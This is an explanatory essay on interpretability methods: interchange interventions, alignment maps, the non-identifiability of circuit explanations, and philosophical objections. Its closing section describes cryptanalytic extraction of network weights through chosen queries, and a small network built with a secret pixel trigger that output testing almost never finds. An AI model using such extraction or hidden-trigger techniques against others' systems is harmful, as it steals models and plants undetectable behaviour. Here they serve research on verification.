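On the base input (1, 1, 0), s is 1 and the output is 1. On the source input (0, 1, 0), s is 0. Inserting this 0 into the base run changes the output to 0 OR 0, which is 0.

The following ReLU network computes the same function:

h₁ = r(a + b − 1); h₂ = r(c); output h₁ + h₂ − r(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

The natural alignment map translates h₁ into s. On the base input, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. Replacing h₁ with its value on the source input, 0, changes the output to 0, as in the algorithm. The network's output after this replacement matches the algorithm's for all 64 combinations of base and source inputs.

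A second network takes a different route:

g₁ = r(1 − a − c); g₂ = r(1 − b − c); output r(1 − g₁ − g₂)

It computes (a OR c) AND (b OR c), which always equals (a AND b) OR c. No node computes s, so suppose someone proposes 1 − g₁ instead. The table shows three of the swaps.

| Base | Source | Algorithm | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
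| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second network passes the first test but fails the other two. No other translation of g₁ and g₂ would fix this, because both are 0 on the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while s is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies it to language models.

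The first network above scores 100% and the second scores 69% (44 of 64). A node with no effect on the output would score higher, at 81%, because 52 of the 64 swaps should leave the output unchanged. The second network is right on only four of the 12 swaps that should change the output. The accuracy therefore depends heavily on the choice of test pairs, and means little without a baseline.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) shows in a toy example that training can change a network's internal steps without changing its outputs on ordinary inputs. The paper trains the network to match an algorithm's output after internal values from one input are swapped into the run on another, in both the network and the algorithm. One update raised the network's interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two outputs match, to 100%.

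Probing, an older way to look for a variable, trains a small classifier to predict the variable from the network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information the probe finds. Suppose the first network had a spare node that computed a AND b but had no outgoing connections. A probe would find s there, but swapping the node's value would have no effect. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes this argument for testing variables by intervention.

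### Separate neurons and transformed activations

The simplest alignment maps assign a separate group of neurons to each variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example where two neurons compute r(x₁ − x₂) and r(x₂ − x₁) from binary inputs. Both neurons are 0 if the inputs are equal, and otherwise one is 1. The map translates (0, 0) into "same", and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "different". The algorithm therefore does not depend on which input was larger, and neither does the rest of the network.

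A variable can also be spread over several neurons that carry other variables at the same time. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes p AND q from two hidden values:

H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the proposed algorithm stores p and q separately and then combines them, with H₁ standing for p and H₂ for q. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, setting p to 1 in the algorithm gives "true". The same swap in the network changes H₁ to 0.60 and leaves H₂ at 0.94, so their sum is 1.54 and the output is "false". This is the only one of the 16 possible swaps of H₁ that fails, but a single failure rules out an exact match.

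The hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives two coordinates equal to p and q. Replacing the first coordinate with 1 and rotating forward again changes the hidden values to 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". With this alignment map, every swap matches.

In general, such a swap computes

h_new = R⁻¹(P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base)

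where R is the rotation, P keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to 0, and I is the identity matrix. To find R, Geiger and colleagues use distributed alignment search. They freeze the network and the algorithm, and adjust only the rotation until the two give the same outputs after as many swaps as possible.

They tested this on a network that takes four objects w, x, y and z and decides whether (w = x) has the same truth value as (y = z). The proposed algorithm computes the two equalities, then compares them. In the first hidden layer, a learned rotation reached 100% accuracy. The best alignment from a search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 60%, and the separate-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. With the same settings, rotations in the second and third layers reached only 57% and 50%. These figures are the best of three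 runs, measured on the data used to fit the rotation, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

A perfect score can still leave doubt about which variable the network stores. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. A rotation in the ninth layer gave 100% accuracy for an algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". But a further rotation could split the implication variable into parts that store the identity of each word, with up to 98% accuracy. The layer seemed to hold the two words instead of the relation between them. The same test failed on the equality network, with 51% accuracy, which supports the view that this network represents equality itself.

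With more flexible translations, it can also be debatable whether a circuit implements the step-by-step algorithm. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the equality task, with binary inputs, that computes (w = x) in one variable and the final answer directly from all four inputs in another. It has no variable for (y = z), but a reversible translation can produce one by checking whether the circuit's two variables agree. To force (w = x) to be true in the translated circuit, one has to set the first variable to 1 and also replace the rule for the second, so that it computes only (y = z). Translations need some limit in any case. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without one, under mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it.

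### Compositional interpretation

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Gauderis and colleagues start earlier, by asking how to divide a network into parts. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes fit together. A category contains types of data and processes that turn one type into another. Two processes can be connected in sequence if the first produces the type that the second takes as input. A functor translates one category into another so that connecting two processes and then translating the result is the same as translating each process and then connecting them.

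In their framework, a network's syntax is its wiring, drawn as boxes joined by wires. Its semantics are the functions that the boxes compute. A functor assigns a function to each box, so that the wiring determines how these functions combine into the function of the whole network. A compositional interpretation then consists of two explanations. One assigns a meaning to each box in the wiring, and the other assigns a meaning to each function based on its behaviour. The two must agree:

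meaning of a box = meaning of the function that the box computes

This condition rules out two mistakes. One is labelling a box "colour detector" because of its place in the wiring, without checking what it computes. The other is giving both clipping networks the same explanation because they compute the same overall function, although they work differently.

Descriptions can agree and still be useless, as when every box is described as "some mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore require each box's description to be enough to recover what the box computes, with an error of at most ε. If ε is 0, the recovered boxes together reproduce the network exactly. If ε is larger, errors can grow as they pass through later boxes.

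Many explanations can meet this requirement, and among them Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They borrow the principle of minimum description length, which measures a description in bits:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

The second term measures faithfulness, since a more faithful explanation needs fewer corrections. The method sets a limit on the loss of faithfulness and then minimises the length of the explanation. That length is hard to measure directly because it depends on what the reader already knows. However, it is provably no more than the length needed to describe the wiring and the functions, plus the length needed to explain the functions to a person.

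One example is a classifier that turns 64 input features into four scores, two for animals and two for colours. Each parameter takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

| Division into parts | Wiring | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Shared box feeds the animal and colour boxes | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Shared box feeds only the animal box | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

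In the second version, a shared box compresses 32 features into four numbers and passes them to both output boxes. The colour box also reads the other 32 features directly. The third version removes the wire from the shared box to the colour box, which preserves the classifier's function only if the colour box was not using those four numbers. Removing the wire saves 80 bits and shows that animals and colours have separate mechanisms.

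The ranking depends on how many bits are counted for each box or wire. If each took 80 bits instead of 16, the single box would have the shortest description, at 2,288 bits, even though it explains the least. A shorter description can also have parts that are harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count a simplification as an improvement only if the bits it saves outweigh any extra difficulty in interpreting the parts. They have no direct measure of that difficulty, and rely on the conjecture that people can understand most of the regularities a capable network uses.

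Compositional interpretation adds to causal abstraction a way to look for parts before anyone has proposed an algorithm and a reason to prefer one faithful description to another. The two approaches are compatible, since one can measure the error of each box on data from interventions. So far, the support for the framework comes from proofs and this small calculation, not from using it to make a trained network easier to understand.

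### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first working out what that algorithm is. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Comparing the internal steps of networks requires a fixed level of detail. At the coarsest level, every network follows the algorithm "compute the output from the input", so any two networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva prove that equivalence becomes trivial in this way if one can choose the level freely.

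It is impossible to list every network that implements an algorithm, so their procedure, called Congruity, uses samples:

1. Make two variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Record the hidden activations of all the variants on the same inputs.
3. Check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its sibling, made from the same network, than to those of a variant of the other network.
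4. Repeat this many times in both directions.

The distance between two sets of activations is small if a linear map can predict each set from the other. If q is the share of comparisons in which the sibling is closer, the score is

congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|

If the two networks use the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the sibling is always closer, the score is 0.

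Sun and Toneva first tested the procedure on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms in RASP, four of which begin by sorting the list. One of these four then checks whether the differences between neighbours are all equal, and another checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The two that don't sort look for duplicates, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any count appears twice.

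The researchers compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 networks to follow its internal steps. All 600 networks, which had two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, were more than 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the other two. A score of 0.43 means that a network was closer to one with the same algorithm than to one with a different sorting algorithm in about 79% of comparisons. The measure therefore separates different sorting algorithms less sharply than it separates sorting from looking for duplicates.

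The networks vary in size, so the test is unlikely to be detecting only similar architectures. However, all 100 networks for each algorithm learned from the same compiled transformer, so they may share more than the algorithm. Networks that had learned the same algorithm independently would be a harder test case.

The second experiment used pretrained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of the attention heads outside the circuit with those from a sentence in which the two names were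 swapped.

Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies and suggests that a researcher could learn how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model solves this task by studying the 160-million-parameter one. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment because the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations differ even if the algorithm were the same. Two of the Pythia models also had unexpectedly high congruity with a GPT-2 model, and the reason is unclear.

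Sun and Toneva also used congruity to compare how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech, and found an average score of 0.48. The score was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or the punctuation at the end of a sentence, which depend heavily on grammar. It was no higher than average for articles and prepositions.

Even when the score is high, someone still has to interpret one of the networks to learn what the shared algorithm is. The test also needs access to hidden activations and the ability to change individual components. Outputs alone would not separate the 600 permutation detectors by algorithm, because those that sort and those that look for duplicates give the same answer on almost every list.

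## Why many incompatible descriptions pass the same tests

Swapping internal values can rule out a proposed algorithm, but more than one algorithm may pass the test. Weaker tests rule out even fewer, and the best program for an attention head was often one written for a different head. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. They call two explanations incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour and are judged by the same tests, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

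### Every circuit in a small XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three nodes each to compute XOR. The network is small enough for a computer to examine every circuit in it. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

They then looked for ways to read the nodes of these circuits as logic gates. A reading divides each node's activations into "true" and "false". A reading is consistent if the truth values in one layer always determine those in the next. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

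A simpler network shows how one circuit can have two readings. With r(x) = max(0, x) as before, it computes XOR as

h₁ = r(a + b); h₂ = r(3 − 2a − 2b); output 6 − 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs a and b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a node counts as true when its value is at least 1. Then h₁ computes "a or b", h₂ computes "not both", and the output is true when both nodes are true. If instead h₁ counts as true only at 2 and h₂ only at 3, then h₁ computes "a and b", h₂ computes "neither", and the output is true when both nodes are false. Both readings are consistent on all four inputs.

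An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. If we run the network on the base input (0, 0) but set h₁ to 1, its value on the source input (1, 0), the output becomes 6 − 3 − 6 = −3, which is false if only outputs above 0.5 count as true. The first reading wrongly predicts "true" because both of its gates are now true, while the second correctly predicts "false", as well as the result of every other swap.

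However, swaps did not remove the ambiguity in the trained network. In a second search, Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms. They listed 56 formulas for XOR of depth three or less that use only "and", "or" and "not", and tested two algorithms in this network. For each, they looked for groups of nodes that could stand for its intermediate variables with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm, even after leaving out narrower versions of the same mapping.

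The number of circuits may exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single edge. In other respects the totals are too low, because the search for readings left out those that spread a gate over several nodes, and the search for mappings covered only two algorithms.

### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two nodes to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network's components, so the full number of circuit readings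 is higher.

Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three nodes per hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. They had expected a fall because a network with more to do should use its activations more efficiently. Language models are far larger than these networks and are trained on far more varied data. If both trends hold for language models, their size increases the number of explanations and their varied training reduces it.

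Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 128 nodes and several much smaller layers at the end. They searched only the final part, which takes three values as input and has two hidden layers of three nodes, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. But the part they searched is hardly bigger than the XOR network, so the result is better evidence that the problem persists with realistic data than that it persists in large networks.

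### A theorem about flexible maps

The mappings in the XOR network assigned activations directly to the values of variables. Sutter and colleagues study alignment maps that may first transform a layer's activations in any reversible way. Their theorem has five premises:

1. One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of strings of text and of digital images.
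2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

If all five conditions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the task, there is an alignment map under which the network and the algorithm agree after every interchange intervention.

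The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If the activations at a layer identify the input, a flexible map can recover the input, run the algorithm on it up to the variable in question, and return the result as if the layer had stored it. The third premise is needed for the swaps. A swap combines one input's value for the variable with the rest of another input's information, and usually no real input has that combination. The map can therefore translate it into any activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The resulting match is weak evidence about the network because the map itself has carried out the algorithm's computation.

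The theorem does not apply to some small networks because they fail its second premise. One example is the network that computes (a OR c) AND (b OR c), whose hidden nodes have the same values on some inputs that differ in a AND b. Transformers are less likely to fail this premise. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different hidden values at every layer, assuming unlimited numerical precision.

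The second premise isn't a problem if the map can only rotate the activations, since a rotation generally can't run an algorithm. The theorem therefore depends on both activations that retain the whole input and a map that can compute any function of them.

### Random language models that pass

Sutter and colleagues tested how easily such maps can be learned. One task was to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence, as in the comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia models. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They trained a reversible neural network with up to eight layers as the alignment map.

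With this map, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. An untrained model can't complete the sentences, so these models don't satisfy the fifth premise and the theorem doesn't apply to them. The alignment map must have learned to do the task itself, using the information the random weights preserved about the sentence.

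The largest of these models began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The eight-layer map was nearly perfect before, during and after this change. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

In the earlier experiments on comparing pairs of objects, rotations matched the proposed algorithm well only in the first hidden layer. With more flexible, non-linear maps, all three layers matched it almost perfectly, so the finding that set the first layer apart disappeared.

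Training can fail to find a map even when one exists. Even the non-linear maps stayed at about 50% for another algorithm for the same task, whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps were too small, because the activations seem to contain the object's identity.

### Newman's objection to pure structure

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before neural networks. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world that nobody perceives. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explains what "structure" means using a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots and lines have nothing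 else in common with people and acquaintance.

Newman objects that any collection of things can have any structure that its size allows. For example, we can make any four things form a ring by choosing four suitable pairs and defining a relation that holds only for those pairs. We therefore learn almost nothing from the claim that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, except how many things there are.

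Newman argues that excluding "fictitious" relations, those defined by a list of pairs, isn't enough, because a real relation can have the same structure and still be trivial. For example, if we name one object with a Latin letter and three with Greek letters, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" connects the first object to each of the others. Russell would have to exclude trivial relations and keep important ones, but he has no basis for choosing if all we know about a relation is which objects it connects. Newman concludes that we must know something about the relation itself, such as that it connects events that are close together in space and time.

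The objection applies only partly to neural networks. We know far more than their pure structure, because their inputs and outputs have fixed meanings and their weights show how each activation depends on others. But the objection does apply to an algorithm's intermediate variables if we claim only that some map gives them the right relations. An unrestricted alignment map then plays the same role as Newman's list of pairs.

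### Putnam's argument about automata

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) goes through the proof, which assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.

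Consider a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Let s₁ be the set of all physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Then define

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock goes through the sequence a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, and Putnam extends the argument to automata with inputs and outputs.

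Chalmers replies that this match covers only what happened in those seven minutes. To implement an automaton, a system must also be such that it would have behaved correctly in situations that did not arise. The rock would still have to move from state a to state b if conditions had been slightly different. Any automaton states that never came up also need physical counterparts that would have behaved correctly. Researchers intervene on neural networks for a similar reason, to test how they behave in situations that would not otherwise have arisen.

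But Chalmers also shows that this requirement is too weak for automata without inputs. Any system that contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set can meet the requirement. The clock goes through a sequence of states, and each dial setting gives a separate copy of that sequence. We can map the first copy to the states that the automaton goes through on one run, and the other copies to runs that start from the remaining states. Chalmers therefore moves to automata whose states have several components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the physical system.

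Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger argument of this kind. According to the theorem, every algorithm for the task still fits when separate variables must have separate parts, at least after the translation, and the response to interventions must be right.

Chalmers rejects the objection that a and b are unnatural states, because there seems to be no objective line between natural and unnatural states. Newman made nearly the same point about the line between important and unimportant relations. Anyone who wants to exclude alignment maps for being too complicated has to explain where they draw the line and why.

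### Restricting the alignment map

Most researchers allow only linear maps. One argument for this is that later parts of a network can easily read a variable stored linearly, since each node already computes a weighted sum. Geiger and colleagues also know of no case in which a pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's size, so a linear map would miss part of what they store. Linear maps can also be too permissive. Some that Sutter and colleagues tested scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

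Allowing only linear maps also wouldn't have helped much with the XOR network, where the search found 159 mappings without rotating the activations.

### Requiring generalisation

One can also require that a map learned on some inputs work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names absent from the training data, interchange-intervention accuracy was low. The perfect scores therefore depended partly on memorising names, which a general rule about word order should not require.

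Geiger and colleagues treat generalisation as central to explanation. Suppose a child can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, as when the two shapes match and the two faces match. If we explain this by saying that the child compares the two relations, the same steps should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, that explanation was too broad. Geiger and colleagues cite work on language models in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle changed versions of a problem, such as a question about prices in another currency.

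This requirement answers the theorem better than it answers the XOR results. It rules out maps that memorise their training data, but it doesn't help choose between two descriptions that generalise equally well. Apart from the noise added in training, XOR has only four inputs, so once a description passes on all four, there are no new inputs on which to test whether it generalises.

### Preferring short descriptions

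One could use the description-length criterion and choose the shortest description that passes. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, the length would have to include the alignment map, because a short algorithm that needs an enormous map to connect it to the network is not a short description. Geiger and colleagues also value brevity because people and neural networks both seem to learn in ways that favour compressed descriptions, so a short algorithm may be more likely to predict what a network does next.

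In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, however, simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. They suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and give causal evidence for leaving out any component.

### Accepting several explanations

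Researchers may not always need to choose between explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Physicists use both. If the purpose is to predict or control a network's behaviour, several explanations may serve equally well.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence. They keep a permissive definition, under which a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable map exists. Their reason is that such a map in principle lets someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they don't think every such claim explains much, even when it is true. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training, and different purposes may call for different limits on the map.

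This answer avoids the contradiction, but it greatly weakens the bare claim that a network implements an algorithm. On this view, the claim can be true even if the map performs nearly all of the computation, so a reader needs to know which maps the researchers allowed and whether the match held on new kinds of input.

### Different circuits for one mechanism

Some explanations that look incompatible may be variants of a single mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task. A language model sees six words, then ten others, then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control condition. They ran an automatic circuit search three times per condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

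The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Most of the variation therefore appeared even when the search was repeated on words of similar frequency.

These differences had little effect on what the circuits did. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Edges found in only one condition achieved nothing by themselves, but when the researchers added them to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose by 81% to 97% as much as it did on the condition where the edges were found. Interchange interventions also indicated that the models represented rare and common words interchangeably.

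A likely reason is redundancy. The search removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output. When several routes carry the same information, small differences between inputs can determine which route the search keeps.

The tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the same procedure found differences in both the circuits and their effects.

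This makes the problem of multiple circuits less serious. Many of the 85 circuits in the XOR network could likewise be different selections from the same redundant connections, although nobody has tested this. In a related case, the networks that learned to find the most frequent character had different computation graphs that all yielded the same program.

The circuits in the copying task were not fully interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found with more common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger. Their main test could also miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and it did not cover specialisation at particular word positions or inside a component.

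The study also does not establish which algorithm the shared mechanism follows. Two circuits can be interchangeable even when each has hundreds of consistent interpretations as logic gates, and swapping the circuits does not distinguish between those interpretations.

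## Whether a description can be faithful without the parameters

Tests on a network's internal values can leave several descriptions standing, while some descriptions, such as the automata from L*, come almost entirely from the network's answers. One might therefore doubt that anyone needs to look inside the network at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A description is faithful if it gets the network's input-output map right.
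2. Queries, which are inputs that a tester chooses and runs through the network, can determine that map.
3. So nobody needs to inspect the parameters.

The best evidence for the second premise is that, for some networks, queries determine almost all the weights as well as the map.

### How queries can reveal the weights

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treat the weights like the secret key of a cipher, which an attacker tries to work out by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. They look for inputs where a ReLU switches between off and on. The slope of the output changes abruptly there, by an amount that depends on the weights.

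Suppose a network has one hidden node and computes

y = 3r(2x₁ − 4x₂ − 2) + 5

The tester knows this design but not the five numbers. With x₂ = 0, the output is 5 with a slope of 0 near x₁ = 0, and 17 with a slope of 6 near x₁ = 3. The lines through these points with those slopes meet at x₁ = 1, so the node should switch there. A query at x₁ = 1 returns 5, as expected. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced this shortcut, which needs only a few queries instead of the many required by a step-by-step search.

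Next, the tester measures the slopes on both sides of the switch. On one side the output is flat. On the other it rises by 6 per unit of x₁ and falls by 12 per unit of x₂. The node's two weights must therefore be in the ratio 1 to −2. If the tester sets the first weight to 1, the bias must be −1, because the node's sum is 0 at the point (1, 0). The result is

y = 6r(x₁ − 2x₂ − 1) + 5

This is the same function as before. The weights differ from the originals only by a scaling symmetry, which no query can detect.

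If the layer has more nodes, the others contribute the same slope on both sides of the switch, so they cancel when the tester subtracts one slope from the other. Finding the sign of the weights takes an extra step, because r(z) and r(−z) switch at the same inputs and produce the same change in slope. The tester looks for a way to change one node's sum without changing the others. When the tester changes the input this way, starting from the switch, the output stays constant in the direction that turns the node off.

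In a deeper network, the tester doesn't know which layer a switch belongs to. Carlini and colleagues first treat every switch as if it came from the first layer. Different switches of the same first-layer node then give the same weights, and the tester discards the inconsistent results from later nodes. The tester can then use the recovered first layer to calculate its outputs and repeat the procedure on the second. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which was enough to prevent recovery of the third, so the method also refines each layer before moving to the next.

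### The networks recovered so far

Carlini and colleagues used three million queries to recover a digit classifier with one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters. The outputs of the copy and the original differed by at most 2⁻²⁵ (about 0.00000003) on any allowed input. A smaller network with two hidden layers took about 370,000 queries, but for deeper networks in general, the time needed to find the signs of the weights grew exponentially.

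*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed this exponential step and applied the new method to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. But according to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), earlier methods for the other main step, finding the weights up to their sign, could barely recover three layers. The 2025 paper's method consistently recovered at least eight layers of networks trained on handwritten digits or small photographs.

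These methods all use the network's numerical scores. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used only the name of the winning class in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The boundary between two classes is flat where no ReLU switches and usually bends where one does, so the bends carry information about the weights. The four networks they tested had four or six hidden layers with 16 nodes each. Recovery took about five billion queries for the shallower networks and 106 billion for the deeper ones. The copies chose the same class as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs.

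These random inputs were noise, so the agreement rates may not hold for the images the networks had learned to classify. The method also leaves out nodes that are active on at most 1% of these inputs. It left out four hidden nodes across the two deeper networks, and some of them might matter more on real images.

Winning classes also contain less information than scores. Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, never changes which class wins, so the winning classes alone cannot determine the scores.

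### What recovery takes for granted

The tester needs more than the network's answers. Carlini and colleagues assume that the tester knows the architecture, can enter any real numbers, and sees outputs calculated with 64-bit precision. The only assumption they consider fundamental is that the activation function is piecewise linear, as ReLU is. Transformers are not piecewise linear, so the method doesn't carry over to them directly. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) adds that the existing methods don't apply to the larger image networks it studies, which calculate with 16-bit numbers. At that precision, rounding can hide the tiny differences a tester would use to estimate a slope.

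Even when the architecture is known, the function determines the weights up to reordering and scaling only for networks without hidden symmetries. For example, if a node is off for every input, its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the network's output. Zhang and Bölcskei cite experiments in which the probability of such symmetries approached 1 as networks became deeper. When a network has them, the tester can still recover the function, but not necessarily the original's weights.

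If the architecture is unknown, the range of candidates is much wider. For the function that clips a number, a tester who assumes two hidden layers with one node each could arrive at the nested network, and one who assumes a single layer with two nodes could arrive at the parallel network. Both networks fit perfectly, so the only basis for choosing between them is the assumption about the architecture.

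### Rare inputs

Researchers usually describe a network from its outputs by fitting a formula, program or second network to a sample of its answers, rather than by recovering its weights. This is much less reliable on unusual inputs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* tested it by training copies of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. Copies with the same design, training data, random starting weights and order of examples as the original agreed with it on only 93.7% of test images, 73.6% of images altered to cause mistakes, and 65.7% of images made of random pixels.

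A network can also hide a difference deliberately. Suppose a pixel has a whole-number brightness p from 0 to 255, and c is a secret value. With t = p − c, the expression

b = r(t + 1) − 2r(t) + r(t − 1)

equals 1 if p = c and 0 for every other brightness. Five pixels need 15 such nodes. A node in the next layer can then compute

r(b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + b₅ − 4)

which is 1 if all five pixels have their secret values and 0 otherwise. The description "always output 0" is therefore wrong for only one of the 256⁵ = 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

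If a network's output changes for only one combination of inputs in a trillion, a million random queries have about a one in a million chance of finding it. Cleverer queries don't help, because the output is the same for every other combination. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* proves that if each input can take p values, testing some networks of width 3k takes on the order of pᵏ queries, even when the tester sees exact scores.

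Exhaustive testing could still settle this example. At a million queries per second, trying all 2⁴⁰ combinations would take about 13 days. With 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, it would take 40 quadrillion years.

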